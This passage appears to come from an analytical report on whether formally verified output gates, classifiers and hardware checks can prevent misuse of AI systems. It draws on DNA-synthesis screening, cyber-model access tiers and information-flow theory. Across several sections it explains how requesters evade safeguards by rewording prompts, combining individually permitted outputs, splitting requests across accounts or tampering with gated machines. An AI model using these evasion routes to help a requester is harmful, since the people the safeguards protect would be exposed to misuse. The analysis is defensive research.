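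The second requirement means the world model must include the requester, because an output's effects depend on what its recipient does with it. If the set of human behaviours in the model includes extortion, encryption software fails, because some recipients could use it for extortion. If the set leaves extortion out, encryption software may pass, but the proof then assumes that the misuse it was supposed to prevent won't happen. No approach that relies on the output alone seems to avoid both problems. A designer could vary the set by requester, but that requires vetting people, which a proof can't do.

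Tegmark and Omohundro go further and claim that proofs can "eliminate misuse" of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). They include misuse by people who download an open model, because compliant hardware won't run code that violates its specifications. They compare this to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it may sell a drug. For AI, the law would require makers of powerful hardware to build in the enforcement, which would then be automatic.

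The claim follows only if three conditions hold.

**The restriction is correct.** Every harmful output must lie outside *I*. If even one lies inside, a malicious requester can ask for it and receive it with a valid proof. Malicious requesters will look for such outputs, perhaps with the AI system's help. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a related problem, Goodhart's law. A measurable stand-in for harm may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once somebody optimizes against the stand-in. A restriction that works for ordinary requests may therefore fail for malicious ones.

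The added specification can prevent misuse only if there is no way to use the model without going through the gate. Tegmark and Omohundro call for global industry standards because anyone with an ungated model and a computer that will run it can ignore the gate. Similarly, an engineer with direct access to a company's model can bypass the gate that customers use.

The requester must not be able to edit the restriction. If they can, they effectively write both specifications, and premise 2 is true again. This matters in practice because the malicious authorized user may be the administrator. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable meta-contracts", rules enforced by secure hardware that govern how people may change other rules. A meta-contract might prescribe a voting procedure or require every new rule to comply with local law. They also warn against giving small groups too much power, since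 an attacker could persuade, bribe or blackmail the members.

Necula noted that untrusted users could safely define policies if there were an easily checked way to prove theorems such as "all type-safe code is also memory safe". This suggests a way to reduce the number of votes a gate needs. Anyone could replace *I* with a new restriction *I*′ by proving that *I*′ ⊆ *I*, because the new restriction would allow nothing that the old one forbids. Only loosening the restriction would need a vote. However, a malicious person could tighten it to block other people's work, and people would still have to decide who votes. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that no amount of technical work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence captures its government.

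### Refusing whatever nobody has proved

Such a gate releases programs that come with a valid proof and refuses all others, including some that are harmless. It therefore avoids a limit that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as ever deleting a file.

We can construct a harmless program that the gate has to refuse. Let *P* search through all proofs of up to a million lines for a proof that *P* never deletes a file. If *P* finds one, it deletes a file, and otherwise it stops. If such a proof existed, *P* would find it and delete a file, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound proof system therefore contains no such proof. This means *P* never deletes a file, but a gate that accepts proofs of up to a million lines can't release it.

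Few people would ask for *P*. A more common problem is that a proof exists but nobody finds it in time. Tegmark and Omohundro argue, from Gödel's completeness theorem and the finite number of states in any computer, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. Even if they are right, a proof that would take a century to find doesn't help a requester with a deadline.

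The AI system can often avoid the problem by writing programs that are easy to prove safe. Necula and Lee point out that a supplier can insert checks that run with the program. For example, a program might check before each write that it is allowed to use that address. It is then easy to prove that the program never writes to a forbidden address, although the checks slow it down a little.

Extra checks don't help if the restriction itself forbids harmless outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" safety conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Conservative conditions are easier to write than exact ones, but the gate will block every safe output that doesn't meet them.

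How much these refusals cost depends mainly on how rare malicious requests are. Suppose a gate receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. It stops 90 of those and refuses 2% of the legitimate ones. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Requests | Refused | Released | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
| All | 20,088 | 979,912 | 1,000,000 |

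The gate refuses about 222 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops. If each legitimate refusal costs the requester $50 in lost work, stopping one malicious request costs about $11,000. Whether that is a reasonable price depends on the harm a typical malicious request would cause, which could range from junk mail to a pandemic. Only one refused request in 223 is malicious, so a refusal is also very weak evidence of malice. Reviewing every refusal for ten minutes would take the operator more than 3,300 hours.

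If a fraction *m* of requests is malicious and the gate stops a fraction *s* of those and refuses a fraction *r* of the legitimate ones, it refuses *r*(1 − *m*)/(*sm*) legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops. When *m* is tiny, this ratio can be large even if *r* is small. Applying the restriction only where malicious requests are concentrated reduces the ratio. If all 100 malicious requests were among 10,000 of a recognizable type, a gate that applied the restriction only to that type would refuse 198 legitimate requests, or about two for each malicious one it stopped.

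The calculation overstates how many crimes the gate prevents, because some of the people behind the 90 stopped requests will change their request or go elsewhere. The refusals of legitimate requests will mostly affect people whose work resembles an attack, such as security testers and toxin researchers. They will press the operator to loosen the restriction, or they will move to a system without a gate.

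### What an imperfect gate still adds

A gate can be useful against misuse even if its restriction misses many harmful outputs.

One benefit of a fixed specification is that it can limit the type of output. If the AI system can release only programs in a particular language, or only designs for a particular kind of part, a requester can't get an attack plan in ordinary prose from it. The operator has to define the type carefully, since a sorting routine could contain the plan in its comments. A rule against comments and stored text is easy to check, and barely affects honest requesters who only want to run the program. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an extreme case, an AI system that interacts only with a theorem prover and may only add to a library of formal facts. They propose it as a way to limit the AI's own power, but it would limit a malicious requester too.

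The operator can also keep a signed record of each request, containing both specifications and the released output. If requesters sign with a private digital key, they can't easily deny what they asked for. Investigators who find a harmful program could then search the records for it. A formal specification shows exactly what properties the requester wanted, which a long conversation often doesn't, but it shows very little about why. The signature also identifies a key rather than a person, so the activist who ran a campaign on stolen API keys would have left records pointing to the victims of the theft.

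Outsiders can also audit the restriction. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this an important benefit of formal specifications because it lets regulators and the public challenge the assumptions behind a safety claim. They add that parties who barely trust each other could check the same proofs against the same specification, much as verification has helped states agree on nuclear treaties. Publishing the restriction shows malicious requesters where its gaps are, but it also lets honest reviewers look for them, and it doesn't help requesters obtain a valid proof for an output that violates the restriction.

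### Trained refusals and classifiers

Besides training models to refuse harmful requests, many AI companies use classifiers, separate programs that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful and block it if the estimate is too high. Both safeguards work on ordinary prose without a formal definition of harm, and both can consider context, including a stated purpose. A classifier might block an extortion note that no imposed specification would cover.

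They lack a guarantee for inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests in a test. We can expect a similar rate for similar requests, but malicious requesters can keep rewording theirs until one gets through. Tegmark and Omohundro cite *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* for a more general claim, that training which reduces unwanted behaviour without eliminating it leaves a model open to adversarial prompts. Rewording doesn't help against a proof gate, because the gate checks whether the proof establishes the required property of the output.

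Adding classifiers helps less than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two safeguards each fail at most once in *n* cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. They suggest this could apply to using several models to detect malicious inputs. If two classifiers each miss one malicious request in a hundred, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in ten thousand. But if developers trained both on similar examples, a disguise that fools one may well fool the other, and a malicious requester will look for such a disguise.

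A proof gate and a classifier fail for different reasons, which is an argument for using both. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend several layers of protection. But each layer adds its own refusals. In the invented example, ten malicious requests got past the gate. Suppose a classifier then stops five of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate requests that the gate released. It would refuse about 9,800 more legitimate requests, or nearly 2,000 for each additional malicious request stopped, compared with 222 for the gate.

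## Whether harm can be written as a property of an output

An imposed specification prevents misuse only if *I*, the set of outputs it permits, contains no harmful outputs. Someone therefore has to define formally which outputs are harmful. The difficulty of doing so depends on how much the definition has to describe besides the output itself.

### From programs to people

Some restrictions concern the output alone. For example, an operator might require that a program open no network connection. To prove this, the AI system needs only the program, the semantics of the programming language and a list of the operating-system calls that open connections. The proof doesn't depend on where the program will run or what anyone wants it for. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of modelling the world by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They put specifications that hold in every possible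 world at the top, since these need no world model.

Such restrictions, however, are only loosely connected with harm. A ban on network access would block a harmless weather app but not a program that wipes a hospital's patient records without a network connection.

Other restrictions concern what an output does in a particular setting. Consider a controller that switches a pump on and off to fill a gas tank, with the restriction that the pressure must stay below 10 bar. The program handles only sensor readings and switching commands, so a proof about pressure needs a model of the tank. Suppose the model makes three assumptions:

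- while the pump is on, the pressure rises by at most 0.3 bar per second;
- while the pump is off, the pressure doesn't rise;
- the sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 bar.

Once a second, the controller reads the sensor and runs the pump for the next second only if the reading is below 9.5 bar. So whenever the pump runs, the true pressure is below 9.6 bar at the start of that second and below 9.9 bar at the end. With the pump off, the pressure can't rise. A tank that starts below 9.9 bar therefore stays below 9.9 bar.

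Engineers can measure all three quantities. But a requester who wants the tank to burst can fit a stronger pump after the gate releases the controller, and the proof then no longer applies. The restriction also covers only one way of hurting people. A requester can leave the pump alone and use the controller in a workshop that makes nerve agent, where it works as well as it does in a brewery.

The most ambitious restrictions concern consequences for people. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice, and they say a robust version would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts in complicated ways. For example, a list of cleaning products that are dangerous to mix protects most readers, but a few could use it to choose what to mix. A proof that the list harms nobody would need a model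 of who will read it and what they want.

"Harm" is also vague, as the same paper acknowledges, and people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but applying them to an output still requires facts about its readers.

Dalrymple and colleagues also mention the possibility of forbidding advice that the AI system itself "believes" to be harmful. That would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for a model whose workings nobody understands. Those beliefs are also not a property of the output, so a proof about the output couldn't establish that the system had followed the rule.

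A restriction that more closely matches harm needs a proof that describes more of the world. A designer can choose a restriction that is easy to prove but misses many kinds of misuse, or one that covers misuse but may be impossible to prove.

### When honest and malicious requesters need the same output

A test of the output alone can't treat an honest requester and a malicious one differently if both need the same output *x*. Such a test is a function *f* that takes an output and returns "release" or "refuse". Since *f*(*x*) has only one value, the gate must release *x* to both requesters or refuse both. More computing power or a better understanding of biology wouldn't change this. Even if a perfect world model forecast what would happen on average after the release of *x*, the test would still give the same verdict for everyone who asks. To treat the two requesters differently, the test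 needs a second input, such as who is asking or where the output will run.

The limit applies only if the two people need the same thing. Let *G* be the set of outputs that would satisfy the honest requester and *B* the set that would serve the malicious one. If *G* contains an output outside *B*, the operator can permit that output and forbid everything in *B*. If *G* lies entirely inside *B*, no restriction on outputs can satisfy the honest requester without also serving the malicious one. In the file-locking example, a program that saves the key on the same computer is in *G* but outside *B* for some firms, as long as the gang can't alter it.

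Information about the requester can be useful even when it is unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand people who ask for *x* is malicious. Each release to a malicious person causes $10 million of damage, and each release to an honest person is worth $5,000. The average release then does about $10,000 of damage and $5,000 of good, so a gate that evaluates only the output should refuse everybody. Now suppose the operator checks who people are and turns away nine in ten malicious requesters and no honest ones. Among those who pass, the average damage per release falls to about $1,000, so the operator should release *x* to them.

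Formal methods can take the requester into account. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines access control as a requirement that every operation be consistent with the rights of whoever requested it. The system looks up those rights in a table. Someone could prove that a gate enforces a rule like this, but the proof would show only that the gate follows the table. People still have to decide who gets which rights, for instance by checking a person's identity and employer, and they can make mistakes or accept bribes.

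### Advanced cyber tools in 2026

An exploit is a program that uses a security flaw to break into a system. A security tester may need a working exploit to convince a company that a flaw is serious, and a criminal may need exactly the same program to break in.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model with unusually strong abilities of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the first model the company has placed at the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

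OpenAI responded by giving different users different levels of access. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews code for security and repairs flaws, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Approved customers of the Daybreak programme can use Astra for common defensive tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers gets the most advanced features. OpenAI plans to expand access for defenders after that through a tier called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so two people can send the same request and get different answers.

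Anthropic has done this even more plainly by releasing one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organizations. At release this applied to the life sciences, and Anthropic said its cybersecurity verification programme would include the model soon.

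Anthropic had made a similar decision in June, when it released an earlier pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted some safeguards for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI had a comparable arrangement, with unrestricted access only for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

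The companies also try to find outputs that help defenders more than attackers, which amounts to looking for a member of *G* outside *B*. A repaired program is a better candidate than an exploit. Anthropic's Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for people to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it, including those without direct access to Mythos 5.1. But a flaw report would also help an attacker who scanned somebody else's code.

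Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine instructions that most customers receive. Anthropic says it drew this line because attackers more often search binaries. It admits that some people do so for innocent reasons, but it blocks them too. In effect, the rule uses the form of the code as a clue to who is asking. A company normally has the source code of its own products, while an outsider often has only the binary. The clue is much weaker for open-source software, because anyone can download the source code.

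Vetting also hinders honest people. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organizations, which leaves out defenders in most of the world. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work, and expects more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 and that its safeguards will still block some harmless requests.

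Both companies' safeguards are trained refusals, classifiers and checks on people, and neither company is discussing proof gates here. Still, both can see what their models produce and have strong commercial reasons to sell their best product to everyone. They check customers anyway, which suggests that they found no adequate way to separate attackers from defenders by looking at outputs.

### Can anyone prove that a DNA sequence is harmless?

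Biology is the field in which advocates and critics of guaranteed safe AI have argued most concretely about whether anyone can specify harm. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed provably safe DNA synthesis machines. A year later, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to screen DNA and similar molecules before a laboratory makes them. Example 4.7 in the later paper has these parts:

- the specification rejects sequences that could help someone produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and accepts sequences with beneficial uses;
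- the world model describes the relationship between molecular structures and disease;
- the AI system verifies, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound.

This aim is very broad because "harmful applications" include anything a malicious person might do with the sequence. The specification therefore concerns consequences for people.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, replied that nobody can build the necessary model in the near future. He pointed out that a sequence can cause harm in several ways, such as by being the genome of a new virus or by being inserted into a human cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Even for viruses alone, he argued, precisely predicting how a new one will affect a person requires simulating the virus and a complete human body over several years.

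Dickson compared this with what researchers had achieved. In 2022, a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal" cell, which has about two billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also requires data on the body's state at the start, and in 2024 scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about one millionth of a human brain.

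Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that the model wouldn't include. They propose to infer those facts from observations and to be suitably conservative about what remains uncertain. Dickson complained that they put this problem in a footnote and offered no solution.

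Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software testing tool, was equally sceptical in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for machines that prove DNA safe for humans, and said this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also objected more generally that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong.

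#### Ammann's answer

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered that Dickson was asking for more precision than a safety proof needs. She argued that predicting how often an infected person will cough would take an enormous simulation, but guaranteeing that a virus can't infect people only requires comparing each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells. In her view, the virus isn't dangerous if, for every pair, a model of a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius shows that the viral protein can't help the virus enter the cell.

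The test is a sound overapproximation because it treats every virus that can enter a cell as dangerous, though many do no serious damage. It also takes much less work. If a virus has 30 proteins and human cells carry 3,000 kinds of surface protein, there are 90,000 pairs to examine, which is a lot of chemistry but far less than analyzing a whole human body.

Ammann is right that Dickson's argument proves too little, because a model doesn't have to be precise to support a safety proof, as the braking example showed. A virus can multiply only inside a cell, so one that can't enter any human cell can't infect anybody, whatever else we don't know about the body.

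Her test is sound only if it includes every way a virus can enter a cell. Influenza viruses, for instance, attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that contained only proteins would leave out the first step of flu infection. Known sugars are easy to add, but the model also has to allow for routes that nobody has discovered. People also differ in their surface proteins, and the test has to cover all the variants. Finally, a computer prediction that two proteins probably won't interact is only an estimate, but a proof needs a guarantee for each of the 90,000 pairs, because one wrong answer is enough to release a dangerous virus.

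#### Harms that need no entry into human cells

Even if the test were perfect, it would establish much less than Example 4.7 requires. The test checks whether a virus can enter human cells, and many biological harms don't depend on that.

A plant virus that can't infect people may still destroy the crop they live on. Some toxins in animal venom block channels in the membranes of nerve cells from the outside, and others act on clotting proteins in the blood. A gene might also enable a microbe to produce a toxic chemical without the gene or the microbe having to enter a human cell. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly include this in their specification. In Dickson's CRISPR example, a person delivers the sequence into the cell, so it doesn't matter whether the sequence could have entered by itself.

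The operator could add a separate test for each of these harms. Each test would need its own model, and some would be much harder to build than a model of a patch of membrane. The operator would also need some reason to think that the list of harms was complete. Completeness matters more for malicious requesters than for accidents, because a malicious requester can choose a harm that the list leaves out.

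#### Therapies that the test would refuse

Ammann concedes that her test would rule out some helpful gene therapies. Many of these use modified viruses to carry a healthy gene into a patient's cells, so they work only if the virus gets in. Vaccines that contain weakened viruses, such as the measles vaccine, also work only if the virus enters cells. A gate that required proof that a virus does not enter cells would therefore block both these therapies and these vaccines.

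She then sketches a more elaborate system that would examine DNA sequences for their ability to bind to proteins in human cell membranes, and tag those that might help something enter a cell. This would also catch some of the venom toxins, since the channels they block are membrane proteins. But it would tag many useful drugs too, including insulin, which works by binding to a protein in the cell membrane.

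To avoid refusing all of these, the system would stock antibodies that can neutralize each tagged protein. Laboratories could then make any sequence except those for which nobody can find an antibody. Clinics would produce antibodies on the spot when needed, and a monitoring network would look for dangerous sequences in the environment. Ammann admits that this is beyond current capabilities, though she expects AI to help.

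The antibodies would make the system much less restrictive, but they would also change what somebody has to prove. The original test was whether a viral protein could help a virus through a membrane. The new one depends on whether an antibody works in a patient, whether clinics can make enough of it in time, and whether the monitoring network detects an outbreak early. These are again questions about consequences for people. A malicious requester could also try to overwhelm the clinics by releasing several pathogens at once.

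#### How much of the dispute remains

The disagreement is partly about what the advocates were proposing. One reader objected that Dickson had attacked an implausibly strong version of the idea. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest the narrower goal of DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Omohundro likewise said that he and Tegmark meant an experts' list of permitted sequences, which doesn't require a model of the body. But Example 4.7 states the broad goal, so Dickson was entitled to criticize it.

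The broad goal seems out of reach for now. Ammann's argument supports a narrower one, a proof that a particular virus can't enter human cells, which would be useful if researchers could build the models. For misuse, though, such a proof would have the same weakness as the pressure controller, because it would exclude one mechanism of harm but wouldn't address the requester's other options.

### Open-ended conversation

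Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI suits fields with solid scientific understanding and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people. She doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is such an open domain that specifying safety formally "seems intractable".

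Even a leading advocate of formal guarantees doesn't expect them to cover conversations in ordinary language. This limit is important because much misuse involves ordinary language, including the attack plans that GAO's investigators obtained.

Dickson gives the example of disinformation. A model's developer can't know in advance whether somebody will post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a friend, so the developer can't tell whose minds the world model should include. Even true statements can mislead. A genuine photograph of a flood is harmless in a history book but misleading if somebody presents it as yesterday's news. No test of the photograph alone could distinguish these uses, for the same reason that no test could distinguish the tester's exploit from the criminal's.

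Operators can still filter prompts and answers. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter outside the model can reliably tell harmful from harmless content.

### Outputs that are harmful only together

All the restrictions above apply to one output at a time, but a requester can ask for several. Suppose a company lets employees ask about average pay, as long as no answer reveals an individual's salary. An employee asks for the average salary in a team of ten and learns that it is $50,000. This doesn't reveal what Anna, a member of the team, earns. The employee then asks for the average among the other nine members, which is $49,000. This answer doesn't depend on Anna's salary. But the ten salaries add up to $500,000 and the nine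 to $441,000, so Anna earns $59,000.

A gate that checks each output separately cannot permit the answer to either of the two harmless questions while forbidding the pair. Let *R* be the set of outputs that a requester has received. The gate ensures that *R* ⊆ *I*. If *I* contains both answers, the requester can get both. If *I* omits one, nobody can get that answer, even alone.

Clarkson and Schneider describe the same distinction for the runs of a computer system. Some policies, such as "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file", apply to each run separately. If *T* is the set of runs the system can produce and *P* is the set of acceptable runs, the system satisfies the policy if *T* ⊆ *P*.

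Other policies, which Clarkson and Schneider call hyperproperties, apply to the whole set of runs. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set *H* of acceptable sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if *T* is a member of *H*. A harmless example is the policy that the average response time over all runs be at most one second. If 99 runs take half a second each and one takes 20 seconds, the average is about 0.7 seconds and the system complies. Whether the slow run is acceptable depends on the other runs, so it can't be judged alone.

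Many policies about secrets have this form. Noninterference, for example, requires that the commands of users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. To check it, we have to compare a run with another that leaves out the high-clearance users' commands. Clarkson and Schneider found that all the information-flow policies they examined were hyperproperties. They don't claim that every such policy is one, because there is no generally accepted definition of an information-flow policy.

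The set-theoretic argument about computer systems also applies to AI outputs. A restriction such as "this requester must not be able to work out Anna's salary" concerns everything the requester has received.

#### Connecting programs that each pass

A related problem arises when a requester connects two permitted programs. Suppose the gate applies the policy about files and networks. One program reads photographs from files and passes them to any program that requests them. The second takes pictures from other programs and uploads them to a website. Each obeys the policy, because the first never uses the network and the second never reads a file. But when they are connected, they read files and send the contents over the network, which the policy forbids. People connect programs like these every day to share holiday pictures, and the same connection would work for confidential documents.

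Computer scientists have studied such failures since the 1980s, starting with security systems built from several parts. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked which security properties survive when people connect secure parts. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) discussed how one such property, noninterference, can fail, and proved McCullough's conjecture that it survives if there is no feedback, meaning that no part's output eventually influences its own input. They also gave a method of connecting parts that preserves noninterference when there is feedback.

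Some security properties hold up better when systems are combined. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes one called restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. Any system made entirely of restrictive parts is itself restrictive. Mantel (2002) found another property that combined systems generally keep, and showed that a combined system can have security properties that its parts lack.

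These results help engineers who design a whole system, because they can choose suitable properties and decide how to connect the parts. The results help less against a malicious requester, who decides what to connect after the gate has released the programs and can add feedback or other programs that never went through the gate. The theorems also concern what users can learn from a system. Nobody has proved anything similar about harm in general, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a formal definition of harm.

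Requesters can also make a program less secure by removing part of it. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, and the system satisfies it because 0 and 1 are always both possible. If somebody deletes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret and violates the policy, even though it does nothing that the original couldn't do. This can't happen with a policy that applies to each run separately, because removing behaviour never breaks such a policy.

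#### A gate that remembers

The operator can deal with some of these problems by keeping a record *R* of what each requester has received. Before releasing a new output *x*, the gate would require a proof that *R* together with *x* is still an acceptable set. In the salary example, the gate would release the answer to whichever question came first and block the answer to the other.

To rule out harmful combinations of outputs, the operator has to specify which combinations are harmful, which is at least as hard as specifying which single outputs are. The number of combinations also grows quickly. 1,000 outputs form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. A proof doesn't have to check them one at a time, just as a proof about a sorting program doesn't check every list. Clarkson and Schneider show how to extend ordinary proof methods to some hyperproperties, but they didn't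 find a complete method for all of them.

The record also has to cover everyone who shares answers. Two employees could each ask one question and compare what they learned. A group could spread its requests over several accounts or several companies' AI systems, and no single operator would see the whole set. Operators could pool their records to prevent this, but honest customers would then have to accept competing AI companies sharing their requests. Even pooled records would miss information the requester got elsewhere. If the company newsletter has already published the team's average salary, the requester only needs to ask about the other nine people to work out the tenth person's salary.

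## Putting the gate on laboratory machines, chips and drones

A gate on an AI system's output doesn't stop people who use an ungated model or do the work themselves. But some harmful plans eventually need a particular machine. For example, a newly designed virus is only a computer file until somebody makes its DNA.

An equipment gate is a check built into a laboratory machine, chip or drone that makes it refuse every action unless someone shows that the action is allowed. A DNA synthesizer with an equipment gate applies the same check whether a request comes from a gated model, an ungated model or a graduate student with a textbook.

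Gating machines helps only if the harm requires a machine that is rare enough to control. It doesn't help against extortion software, which runs on any laptop, or fraudulent letters, which need no special equipment.

### Provably compliant hardware and provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro call hardware "provably compliant" if it can be proved to meet a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most large AI models) that runs only programs that come with a proof.

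A provable contract governs such a machine. It extends the idea of a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out a transaction once certain conditions hold, to physical actions. The machine receives a request with evidence, and a secure chip checks the evidence and switches on the motor or pumps only if the evidence meets a formal specification. The evidence might be a digital signature from an approved person, a proof about a program, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A drug company could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that every sequence it made was permitted, without disclosing its products.

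Some of the hardware for such a gate already exists. Tegmark and Omohundro point to the secure chips in Apple's products and to Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect secrets inside a processor. They would first protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

The argument for provable contracts is that people would comply because violating one is physically impossible, not because they fear a court. That holds only as long as the machine matches its description in the proof, and a malicious owner can try to alter the machine.

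### One attack, six checks

To show how the checks would work together, Tegmark and Omohundro borrow a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. A terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, spreads it over a city with drones and publicizes the attack through social media bots. They propose a check at every stage:

| Stage | Proposed check | What the check has to establish |
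|---|---|---|
| Designing the virus | The AI system releases only designs that are provably safe for humans | How the design affects the human body |
| Running the AI system | GPUs run only certified programs | That the program has a valid certificate |
| Making the GPUs | Factories sell only GPUs with such checks built in | That the chip contains the check |
| Making the DNA | Synthesizers work only with a proof of safety | That the sequence is safe, or that someone approved it |
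| Spreading the virus | Drones fly only with a proof of safety | Where the drone is going and what it carries |
| Spreading the message | Media platforms require proof that an account belongs to a human | That a person is behind the account |

Six checks give less protection than six independent checks would, because their misses are correlated. The design and synthesis stages both depend on what biologists believe about the sequence, so a dangerous sequence that they consider harmless passes both.

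The terrorists can also skip stages. They don't need drones if they release the virus by hand. They can post their own message, since they are human, and by then the virus is already spreading. For an attack with a newly designed virus, making the DNA is the hardest stage to skip.

### A list of allowed sequences

At the synthesizer, a "proof of safety" means only that the sequence is on the list Omohundro had in mind. Experts, such as a biosafety board, would compile the list, and the machine would enforce it.

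The check could work like this:

1. The board signs the list with its private digital key.
2. A user asks the synthesizer for a sequence.
3. The machine verifies the signature and looks for the exact sequence on the list.
4. If it finds the sequence, it starts the synthesis. Otherwise it refuses.

If *L* is the set of listed sequences, the property to prove is that the machine starts making a sequence *x* only if *x* belongs to *L*. This is a statement about a short program, and proving it requires no biology. Checking whether *x* is in *L* is also fast. In a sorted list of a billion sequences, the machine can find any entry, or establish that it is missing, in about 30 comparisons.

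The engineers can't determine whether a sequence is harmless, so they have a cheap chip check whether it is on the list *L*. The board decides which sequences are harmless, and it can use experiments, experience and judgement without having to prove its answer. If *S* is the set of safe sequences, the scheme protects people only if *L* ⊆ *S*, and we have to trust the board on that.

#### Researchers who need something new

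A list of this kind suits a laboratory that makes the same few hundred sequences every year, but it seriously hinders research, because researchers often want sequences that nobody has made before. There are more than 10³⁰ possible sequences of just 50 letters, so the board can never list more than a tiny fraction of them.

A chemist who wants to improve an enzyme made of 300 amino acids could replace each one with any of 19 others, which gives 5,700 variants with a single change and about 16 million with two. If the board spent ten minutes on each of the 5,700, it would need 950 hours for one chemist's first experiment.

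The board could instead approve a rule, such as "this enzyme with up to two changes". That would save the chemist's project, but the board would be approving millions of sequences that nobody has examined. It would be assuming that small changes don't make a harmless enzyme dangerous. That is probably true for most enzymes, but it is a biological claim that the proof about the machine doesn't cover.

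Delay can also lead to deaths. In January 2020 Moderna settled the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. The vaccine encodes a protein from a pathogen that was then new and poorly understood, so a cautious board would want to think about the sequence before approving it. A board would need an emergency procedure, and a malicious requester could try to exploit it.

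Laboratories could have different lists, so that a vaccine developer may make sequences that a brewery may not. This would reduce the burden considerably. But it brings back the question of whom to trust, since a malicious employee of the vaccine developer could use the longer list.

### What a proof about the synthesizer leaves open

A proof that the control program obeys the list says nothing about whether the list is right. It also leaves other gaps.

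Errors in the chemistry sometimes cause a DNA synthesizer to add a wrong letter even when its program gives the right instruction. Tegmark and Omohundro treat this as a research problem. They want a way to bound the error that arises when engineers describe a physical device as a computation, for devices ranging from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers.

Somebody may also open the casing. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation and electric and magnetic fields. If the sensors detect tampering, the machine erases its cryptographic keys, and it might also destroy dangerous materials or disable itself. Ideally, there would be a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but Tegmark and Omohundro include this among the problems they hope others will solve. They also warn that attackers could trigger the defence on purpose.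 For example, a vandal might be able to make a hospital's synthesizer destroy itself by shaking it, without having to get past the list.

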